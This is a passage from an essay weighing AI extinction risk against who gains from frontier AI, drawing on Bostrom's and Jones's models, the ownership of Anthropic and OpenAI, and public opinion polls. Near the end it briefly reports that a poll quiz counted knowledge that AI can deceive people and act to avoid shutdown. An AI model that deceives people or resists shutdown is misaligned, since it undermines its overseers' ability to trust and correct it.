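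Access also affects Bostrom's argument about the worst-off. Suppose a rich man has 40 years left and is certain to get a treatment that adds 20 years, while a poor woman has 30 years left and a 1 in 100 chance of getting it. He should accept a risk of up to 33 percent, but she should refuse anything above 0.7 percent. Giving extra weight to her interests would then favour waiting. If she had only one year left, however, even a 1 in 10 chance of the treatment would justify a risk of up to 67 percent. Desperately ill people can therefore rationally accept risks that healthy people should refuse.

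The risk people should accept also depends on whether they know in advance who will be left out. If everyone has an equal 1 in 10 chance of getting the 1,400-year treatment, everyone should accept a risk of up to 77 percent. If one person in ten is certain to get it and the others know they won't, nine people in ten should refuse any risk, even though average life expectancy after success is the same. A defender who cites the average in the second case is asking people to reason as if they didn't know whether they were rich or poor. Rawls also asked people to reason this way, but he didn't think they would base their choice on the average.

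### Higher incomes

Most people probably expect AI to affect their income before it affects how long they live. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for economic growth. (A journal published the work as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).)

Jones imagines that each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. The values American policymakers place on life imply that a year of an average American's life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing it is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. The 10 percent gain is larger, so it is worth using AI for another year. But as people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life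 is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which Jones measures with gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as income grows.

| Gamma | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
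| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, while the gain is only 10 percent, so nobody should start, whatever gamma is. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. The model is more useful for showing why people who agree about the risk can disagree about whether to take it.

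Because of this ceiling, if gamma is 2, even infinite wealth would make an average American's life only about one-sixth better, so no amount of wealth could justify more than a 14 percent risk of death. Jones makes an exception for longer lives, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. That is why Bostrom's thresholds can be so much higher.

In Jones's simple model, everyone's income grows at the same rate. An example with two people shows what unequal growth would change. Both start with an average American income, and AI multiplies their combined income by ten. They could share the gain equally, or one could take all of it and end up with 19 times as much as before. The example is not Jones's, but the following figures come from his assumptions about well-being.

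| | Highest acceptable risk, gamma 1 | Highest acceptable risk, gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Either person, if they share equally | 28% | 13.0% |
| The winner, if one takes everything | 33% | 13.6% |
| The loser, if one takes everything | 0% | 0% |
| Going by their average well-being, if one takes everything | 20% | 7.3% |

If gamma is 2, taking the other person's share barely changes the risk the winner should accept, but it leaves the loser with no reason to accept any. The unequal division also nearly halves the risk that is worth taking for the two of them together. So even someone who cares only about total well-being has a reason to object to very unequal gains. (This reason disappears if one adds up money instead.)

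The gamble can be a bad one even for people who share in the gains. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, an average American whose income grows by less than 6 percent a year should want to stop, even if the whole economy grows by 10 percent.

Jones agrees with Bostrom that poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. If gamma is 1, someone who consumes a fiftieth as much as an average American should accept the 1 percent risk if her income grows by a little over 2 percent a year. But that growth has to reach her. In this version of the model, a year of her life is worth about $1,700 to her, compared with $250,000 for the American. That low valuation can also be used against her, because a government that added up such sums would give almost no weight to the danger she faces.

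In Jones's simple model, incomes don't grow without AI, so AI looks better than it would if compared with ordinary growth. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include ordinary growth and the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing is best in some cases where the original results had not shown this.

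Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year to make AI safer is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers. At American valuations of life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. A person who would accept frontier AI over no AI at all could therefore still reasonably object if developers and governments hadn't paid for the safer version.

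### Future generations

Jones's result on safety spending and Bostrom's timing models give no weight to people who don't exist yet. Bostrom chose this restriction deliberately and left for future work what he calls an impersonal perspective, in which the lives that future people could have also count. In a 2003 paper, he had argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

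Living people may also care about future generations. Bostrom accepts that someone might want to wait for the sake of a grandchild, but he thinks people's wish to save their parents and grandparents roughly cancels this out. That may be right for relatives alive now, but it doesn't work for unborn great-grandchildren, because they have no illness that an early launch could cure.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how much concern for future generations could lengthen the wait. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months, after which people can expect to live 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years. The same sacrifice lengthened every wait in Bostrom's basic timing table by at least four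 years.

Concern for the future lowers the acceptable risk more for people who may not get the treatment. Suppose the farmer cares about humanity's survival as much as she cares about her own remaining 40 years, and expects humanity to survive without AI. If she were certain to get the 1,400-year treatment, this concern would lower the highest risk she should accept only from 97 to 94 percent. With a 1 in 100 chance of getting it, the figure would fall from 25 to about 15 percent.

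Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill nearly everybody so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet for anyone who cares about the future, the plan is better than the gamble, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, and that the plan would also leave people with very unequal outcomes. The first part of his reply defends a government that permits AI better than it defends a laboratory that builds it.

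Participants in the discussion disagreed about how much people care about the distant future. One cited falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as evidence that they care little, while another cited governments' long-term plans for nuclear waste. A participant who shared Bostrom's focus on the living added that if every possible future person counts, the billions alive today hardly matter. This is a good reason not to let the unborn outweigh everyone else, but someone can accept this and still think that human extinction would be worse than eight billion separate deaths.

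### Prospects and preferences

Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper and objects in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He also complains that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences, including Häggström's own concern for future generations. He expects that most ordinary people would think it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

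A defender could say that these people are confused and that Bostrom's calculations show what they really want. Häggström calls this paternalism and rejects it when pursuing a longer life might carry a 95 percent chance that everyone dies. The argument is also weak because someone can prefer 40 safe years to a small chance of 1,400 without making an arithmetic mistake. She may not want a life that long, or she may doubt that the treatment will reach her.

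Bostrom answered similar complaints on the forum. Jan Kulveit had objected that the paper treats the decision as one for a social planner, as if a patient's wishes had no bearing on whether to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. He said his focus on existing people's well-being was only one part of a more plausible moral view. He also expected that whatever process settles the matter would not be fully legitimate, so he thought it was worth knowing which way to push.

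This is a reasonable defence of the paper as advice, but it does not answer Häggström's main objection. A patient who agrees to heart surgery risks only his own life, while a laboratory that launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused. The models are more useful to those people for making up their minds. If the farmer puts the risk at 10 percent and her chance of the 1,400-year treatment at 1 in 1,000, she can work out that the launch would shorten her life expectancy by almost three years.

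## Who captures the gains so far

Whether the farmer has a reason to accept the risk from frontier AI depends on how much of the gain reaches her. The Kantian objection assumes that few people gain, but "gain" can mean at least four things. Shareholders gain profits and more valuable shares. Users gain when an AI system is worth more to them than they pay for it. Countries gain power over other countries. And people may one day gain longer lives or higher incomes, though nobody has gained these from AI yet.

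The same people don't always get all four. A student in Nairobi may get free tutoring from a chatbot but own no shares in AI companies, while a retired dentist in Ohio may own such shares through a pension fund and never use a chatbot.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, worry that talk of extinction distracts people from sharing AI's benefits and risks fairly. They also point out that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they offer ethical guidance, because they make money from AI. That conflict is also a reason for caution when a company says its product will benefit everyone.

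### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic's ownership is unusually easy to trace because the company had to disclose it to sell shares to the public. It filed for the offering on October 26, 2026, and trading began on November 19. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion from the public offering, plus $26 billion from a private sale to seven chip and cloud companies.

The table values each holding at the offering price of $83 a share. The figures for the founders, the public buyers and everyone else are estimates based on the published share counts.

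| Owner | Share of the company | Value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $161 billion | Almost none |
| Google | 13.4% | $147 billion | Almost none |
| The seven founders | About 13% | About $139 billion | A majority on most matters |
| Buyers in the public offering | About 8.5% | $93.5 billion | A share of the remaining 49.9% |
| Everyone else, including employees and earlier investors | About half | About $560 billion | Varies |

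Amazon and Google have gained the most. Together they have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic and have a paper profit of roughly $260 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all into shares.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give most of it away, though the pledges aren't legally binding. The offering also made thousands of employees very rich, and the company has more than 400 venture investors. So "few" means thousands of people and hundreds of funds, which is still a tiny part of humanity.

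Private individuals could also buy shares. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that up to 20 percent of the offering was for them, which comes to at most about 1.7 percent of the company. Most of the growth in value came before they could buy. The investment firm Iconiq has put in more than $6 billion since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion, while someone who paid $83 a share in the offering was up about 2 percent by the Friday afternoon of that week.

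Singapore's taxpayers and some American savers also own a little of Anthropic without having chosen to. GIC (2026), which invests Singapore's public reserves, helped lead a funding round in May 2026, and the American fund manager Fidelity took part.

Share ownership in general is very uneven. In 2025, according to the Federal Reserve, the richest 1 percent of American households held about half of the shares and mutual funds that households owned outside pension plans, while the poorer half held about 1 percent. Most people in the world own no shares.

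### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have almost no votes. The founders have most of the control, through a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

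At Anthropic, the largest beneficiaries are not the main decision-makers. Amazon and Google do have influence in other ways, since they rent much of its computing power to Anthropic and resell its models. But an ordinary person who buys a share gets part of the profits and practically no say over the risk.

American securities law requires companies to tell potential investors what could go wrong. Lichtenberg notes that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down. No similar law required Anthropic to warn the farmer, who could lose her life as well as her savings.

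OpenAI has a different structure. Since October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the board of the company that builds the models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then owned 26 percent of the company, with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent. The company has since raised a great deal of money, which has probably reduced these percentages.

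The Japanese firm SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13 percent, according to *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), Sina's report on SoftBank's November results. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that investors were expected to value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion that month. At that valuation, SoftBank's stake would be worth about $160 billion.

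OpenAI is a partial exception to the claim that a few private owners take the profits, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, holds a stake that could in principle benefit anyone. Very little of that money had reached anyone by the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's grants for that year at about $41 million, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

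### Share prices and profits

Most of this wealth rests on profits that investors expect later, perhaps from the same powerful systems that create the danger. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the company would need about 140 years to generate the $1.1 trillion at which the market valued it on its second day of trading.

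Expectations can also change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to about $85 by the following afternoon. Estimates of the company's value differ even at the same share price. Using a closing price of about $97, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a value of $1.3 trillion, while *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) gives $1.75 trillion. The higher figure probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

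However, shareholders are the people best placed to get paid before a catastrophe, because they can sell an expectation for money. Each founder sold about $280 million of stock in the offering. If AI kills everyone in 2035, a founder will have had nine years to enjoy that money, while the farmer will have had nothing.

Realised profits are harder to attribute to AI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue between July and September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Microsoft must pay for chips and electricity out of that revenue. Its net income for the quarter rose 32 percent from a year earlier, to $36.6 billion, but *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the rise was 18 percent without the effect of Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, which had shown a large loss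 a year earlier.

Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Google has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. Google may count that spending as revenue while its stake rises in value because Anthropic is growing. Adding up every company's announced gains would therefore overstate how much new wealth AI has produced.

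### Labour's share of income

If AI were already moving income from workers to owners, labour's share of national income should fall, and in the United States it has. According to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929.

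Little of this can confidently be attributed to AI, because the share fell by several percentage points between 1970 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Economists have blamed weaker unions, foreign competition, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies, and they still disagree about how much each matters.

AI could also lower labor's share of income without replacing any workers. If companies buy many more chips and chipmakers earn enormous profits, total profits grow faster than wages. Microsoft's quarterly net income rose $8.9 billion from a year earlier, an increase equal to roughly 0.1 percent of American income in that quarter. Gains of that size at several companies could matter, but they would explain only a small part of the decades-long decline in labor's share.

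Labour's share of income also leaves out most of what AI shareholders have gained, because national accounts don't count a rise in share prices as income. The $260 billion that Amazon and Google have made on Anthropic doesn't lower labour's share. So even if that share had held steady, the gains might not have been widely spread. Its fall also doesn't show that AI has made workers poorer.

### Which countries gain

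The United States is far ahead by company value. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and ABC News puts the combined value of Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia at $12.5 trillion. AI accounts for only part of that, since Apple mostly sells phones. Foreign investors such as SoftBank and GIC own some of the shares. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips and much of the memory that AI needs.

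Computing power is also concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), collected data on about 500 large computing clusters and found that about 75 percent of their combined performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and the shares may have changed since because the clusters are growing quickly. But no plausible correction would give most countries a large share.

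The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from the United Nations' trade and development body, UNCTAD, found that 100 companies, most of them in the United States and China, paid for 40 percent of the world's corporate research and development. It also counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that took part in none of the major international initiatives on governing AI. People there are exposed to the risk from AI, but their governments have little say over it.

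Power differs from the other gains because it is relative, so one country's gain is a loss for others. If AI gives the American government a military advantage over every rival, the farmer's country may lose even if AI makes her food cheaper. Ordinary Americans may not gain much either. Some will feel safer, but others may fear a government with that much power over its own citizens.

A country can also use AI heavily without building it. Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, that 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 28 percent in the United States, which ranked 24th. In the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the global North, about a quarter of working-age people used AI, compared with about 14 percent in the global South. That gap had grown over the previous six months. Microsoft sells AI and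 based these estimates partly on data from its own products, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

### More than a billion users

In September 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI said that 1.2 billion people used its products every week. That is about one person in seven, and most of them pay nothing. Their choice to use these products is evidence that AI doesn't benefit only shareholders.

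Businesses are also paying for AI. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's total quarterly revenue grew roughly twelvefold. Adoption varies widely by country. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, with 42 percent in Denmark and 5 percent in Romania.

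Free use is hard to value because nobody pays a price for it. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to estimate its worth in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked American users how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and the average was $98. Across about 82 million users, this comes to roughly $97 billion a year. The main AI companies took in only about $7 billion from American sales of generative AI in 2024.

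On these figures, users got far more than the companies did. The estimate could be too high, since people may ask for more money than they would need to give up AI. Part of the $98 may also compensate workers for falling behind colleagues who keep using AI, which would be unnecessary if everyone stopped at once. The estimate also leaves out people whom AI harms, such as a translator who has lost her clients. But it would have to be more than ten times too high to reverse the comparison.

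Cheap competitors help users keep the gains. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. These are usually somewhat less capable than the best American models but good enough for a lot of work, which limits what Anthropic or OpenAI can charge for that work. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used the Chinese company DeepSeek's models two to four times as much as people in other regions. This is evidence that free models can reach people that more expensive models don't.

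Free models don't reach people who lack a device or don't use the internet. In 2025, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were not using the internet. Even where people have access, the models may not suit them. Jecker and colleagues warn that systems built in rich Western countries may fit poorly elsewhere, and cite evidence that these systems are more likely to produce discriminatory results there.

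### Will the innovators keep 2 percent?

Defenders of the laboratories have an even better argument from history. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

Nordhaus inferred this from how profits moved with productivity. He estimated that an innovator at first keeps about 7 percent of what an innovation saves, and that competitors then reduce that share by about 20 percent a year. If a new machine saves society $100 every year from now on, its inventor keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and less than $1 by the tenth. With future money discounted by 10 percent a year, the inventor keeps about 2.3 percent of the machine's total value.

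If AI followed this pattern, even a trillion-dollar company would mean much larger gains for others. ABC News calculates that $1 trillion divided among everyone alive would come to about $122 each. But if Anthropic's $1.1 trillion were 2.2 percent of the value of everything it will invent, the other 97.8 percent would be worth about $49 trillion, or $6,000 per person.

For someone as poor as the farmer, that difference could determine whether the gains make up for the risk. Jones's model values a year of life for someone that poor at $1,700, so a 1 percent risk of losing her remaining 40 years is worth about $680. An equal share of Anthropic's market value would be less than that, but $6,000 would be several times more. The $6,000 figure assumes that she gets an average share, though, and Nordhaus's estimate doesn't show whether she will. He measured how the value was divided between American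 innovators and everyone else, a group that includes people who gained a great deal and people who gained nothing.

AI developers may still keep a larger share of the gains than past innovators did. Nordhaus's figure is an average across the whole economy, and some innovators in that period became extremely rich. Profits fell quickly because imitators could usually catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If the plan works and gives one developer a growing lead, imitators may never catch up.

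An AI developer may not need to sell its invention. The inventor of a better loom sells it to weavers, who compete with one another and pass the savings on to people who buy cloth. A company with AI that could do all the weavers' work might instead make and sell cloth itself. Prices should still fall if many AI companies competed, but they might not if there were only one or two.

Suppliers of chips, power and land for data centres could also capture much of the value, and Nordhaus didn't count the profits of people who merely own something that innovators need. Anthropic has already promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. Even if the laboratories get only 2 percent of the value, consumers may get less than the remaining 98 percent.

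So far the evidence is closer to Nordhaus's pattern, in which consumers get most of the gains from innovation. Several companies have roughly comparable models, and users get a lot for free. But developers competing for customers have good reason to offer low prices now, even at a loss, and to raise them if their competitors drop out. The price of a chatbot in 2026 is weak evidence about who would gain from systems that could replace most workers.

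### Few profit, many gain a little, some gain nothing

The claim that few people profit is well supported. A small group of companies, founders, employees and investors has made hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly on paper. A few private individuals and two boards control the leading developers that have published the most about their ownership. Many more people benefit from AI in other ways, since over a billion find it worth using.

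Users' gains are small compared with the risk. An average American user who values AI at $98 a month gains $1,176 a year. At the value Jones puts on American lives, 40 more years are worth about $10 million, so that gain would justify a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 8,500. If a year of frontier AI development adds even a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, the typical user has lost on the bargain so far. The bargain would then fail the net-gain test for nearly everyone, and its defenders would have to rely on future gains.

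Some people have probably gained nothing, perhaps hundreds of millions of them. Not all of the 2.2 billion people who are offline belong in this group. A nurse may have used a chatbot to help diagnose the farmer's child, or a seed company may have used AI to breed the maize the farmer plants. But such benefits are hard to trace, and nobody has shown that they reach most people who are offline.

For the net-gain test, whether these people will gain in the future matters more than the fact that they have gained nothing so far. A cure for ageing could be expensive for a decade and then cheap, as many medicines have been, and the farmer may live long enough to get it. We can't predict this from current data on shareholders, but the data do show that the people with the most to gain have already been able to turn some of their expected gains into cash. The farmer would have to wait and hope that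 someone chooses to sell her the cure at a price she can pay.

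## What people say about the risk and their share of the gains

Most people have gained too little from AI so far to make up for even a modest risk of extinction, so their willingness to accept that risk should depend on what they expect to gain later. Pollsters have asked many people what they expect from AI, though most of the detailed polls cover only Americans. They have asked much less about what risk people would accept.

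### Who people expect to gain

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 whether AI would ultimately have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on their own lives, and then asked the same about humanity. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) put similar questions about the next 20 years to 5,119 American adults in February 2026.

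| Expected effect of AI | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On own life, October 2025 | 17% | 34% | 32% | 17% |
| On humanity, October 2025 | 10% | 29% | 47% | 13% |
| On self, February 2026 | 23% | 27% | 31% | 19% |
| On society, February 2026 | 16% | 31% | 40% | 13% |

More people expected harm than benefit, and they were more pessimistic about society than about themselves. These answers are compatible with the Kantian objection, although one might expect people who bear the risk while others profit to be more pessimistic about themselves. "Society" mostly means people other than the shareholders who profit, so someone who thinks AI will enrich a few companies and hurt everyone else would naturally say that it will be bad for society.

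If these forecasts are right, the gamble fails the net-gain test for most Americans, since only about a fifth expect AI to do them more good than harm. A woman who expects equal amounts of each has no net benefit to outweigh a risk of extinction, unless she already counted that risk in her answer. The forecasts could easily be wrong, though. The questions were about AI in general, and probably few respondents were picturing Bostrom's cure for ageing.

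A poll by the public relations company Edelman, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), comes closer to asking about the division of gains. About 1,000 people in each of five countries had to say whether "people like me" were more likely to get real advantages from generative AI or to be left behind by it. They also said whether they embraced or rejected the growing use of AI.

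| Country | Expect to be left behind: poorest quarter | Middle half | Richest quarter | Embrace AI | Reject AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 65% | 50% | 47% | 17% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 60% | 38% | 18% | 46% |
| Germany | 59% | 50% | 40% | 16% | 42% |
| China | 36% | 25% | 21% | 54% | 10% |
| Brazil | 33% | 35% | 22% | 35% | 24% |

The question forced people who weren't sure to pick a side, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, nearly half of the richest Americans expected to miss out on the gains.

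### Hope in poorer countries

Bostrom and Jones both argue that people with less have more reason to accept the risk, and people in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI. The Economics Observatory looked at polling that Ipsos did for Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index 2025*. It found that in every country with a GDP per person below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, people expected more benefits than drawbacks. People in richer countries were consistently more pessimistic.

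Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, where a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 16 percent were more excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 19 percent of Indians, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). South Korea, a rich country, is an exception, with the lowest level of concern at 16 percent, and so is Brazil, which Pew lists among the most worried countries. But Brazilians in Edelman's survey were more likely to embrace AI than to reject it, so a country can look hopeful or fearful depending on the question.

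The pattern reverses within rich countries. In the United States, Britain and Germany, the poorest people were the most likely to expect AI to leave them behind, perhaps because a poor person in India sees AI as a doctor she wouldn't otherwise have, while a poor person in Ohio sees it as a threat to her job. Either way, being poor doesn't by itself make people keen on AI, since they also have to believe that the gains will reach them.

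None of this shows what the farmer with no internet connection thinks. Edelman's survey was online, so she couldn't have taken part. Pew Research Center also found that people in poorer countries had generally heard less about AI, so some of their hope may come from not having heard about its dangers. A person can also be excited about AI in daily life without accepting a chance that it kills her.

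### How likely people think catastrophe is

In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 53 percent of Americans thought it likely that AI would someday destroy humanity, including 20 percent who thought it very likely.

It's hard to take this figure literally. In the same survey, 61 percent thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, so at least 24 percent said both. Only 47 percent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6 percent thought AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect to be mostly negative. The question gave no date, and respondents weren't asked for a probability, so they may have meant that destruction was conceivable, or that it might happen in some distant century.

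Asking people to rank risks doesn't show how probable they think those risks are, either. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, 55 percent chose nuclear war, but someone could choose it and still think extinction extremely unlikely.

Researchers have asked some narrower groups to estimate the risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a very similar question. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are not typical. Both questions also included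 outcomes in which everyone survives but loses control of the future.

People can also believe in the danger without it much affecting what they do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. The paper suggests that one reason may be that people find it hard to think about their own deaths. People who respond this way haven't agreed to the risk, though a defender of the laboratories might take the result as a sign that they can live with it.

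### What risk and what conditions people would accept

The most detailed poll on conditions for AI development comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a rush to superintelligence. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The description said that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

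Afterwards, 64 percent said that such AI should never be developed or should be developed only once it is safe and controllable, including 30 percent who said never. Another 16 percent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), puts support for the status quo at only 5 percent. Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as concluding that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the 5 percent figure counts only people who chose "as quickly as possible". People who want normal business processes could also be fairly content with how things are going, so 16 percent is probably a better estimate.

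It is also easy to ask for proof of safety when the question doesn't mention that people would die of curable diseases during a delay, the harm Bostrom's models try to measure. Some of those 64 percent might change their minds if they had a sick parent and had to choose between launching in two years and in twenty.

The poll contains some evidence that people care who gains. Asked to rate possible reasons against developing superhuman AI, 66 percent called human extinction a good reason, and 65 percent said the same about power concentrating in the hands of whoever creates the technology. For AI at the level of a human expert, 63 percent called a massive concentration of wealth and power a good reason to hold back. Education and healthcare for people regardless of location or income was a good reason to develop it for 75 percent, slightly more than the 70 percent who said this about faster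 economic growth.

But people rated each reason separately. Someone who dislikes both extinction and concentrated power might refuse the same risk even if everyone shared the gains equally. 23 percent called extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. Perhaps they thought it wouldn't happen, but some may have misread the double negative.

The answers about benefits are a problem for Bostrom, because many people may value an extra thousand years of life less than he does in his model. Eighty-three percent of people thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Only 58 percent thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22 percent thought it was a bad one. The comparison isn't exact, because the two questions concern different technologies.

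The poll included a quiz about what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72 percent wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed until it is safe, compared with 49 percent of those with low scores. This seems to count against the defender's claim that informed people would accept the risk. However, respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who were already alarmed had an advantage. People who work on AI leaned the other way, with 52 percent supporting unrestricted development. They presumably know a lot about AI, but they also gain more from it than most people do.

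No published study appears to vary how the gains are divided and measure how much extinction risk people would then accept, so the claim that unequal gains make people refuse is plausible but untested. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) examines how perceived risks and benefits affect people's acceptance of AI, but only for legal tasks, where participants rated the possible harm as moderate. Researchers could easily test the claim by describing a 2 percent risk of extinction to everyone, telling half of them that the whole world would share the proceeds and the other half that a few investors would keep nearly everything, and comparing how many in each group accepted the risk.

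### The demand for public buy-in

The Future of Life Institute published its poll on October 19, 2025, and a petition a few days later. The petition, *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it.

The second condition is separate from the first, so the public could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist thought it was safe. If the laboratories couldn't go ahead without the public's support, people could demand a share of the proceeds in return, much as the 100 people in the earlier example could if the project needed all of them.

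But the Statement doesn't define strong buy-in or specify whose buy-in is required. If 70 percent of Americans approved, a supporter in Washington might consider the condition met, though the farmer would still have had no say. It also sets no terms for dividing the gains.

Some American towns have rejected the data centres that AI models run on. But opponents mostly complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so these decisions are about local harms. A town that rejects a data centre avoids the noise but is still exposed to any extinction risk from AI.

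### Using AI and agreeing to the risk

Defenders of the laboratories can point to behaviour instead of polls. More than a billion people use AI, which looks like support for it.

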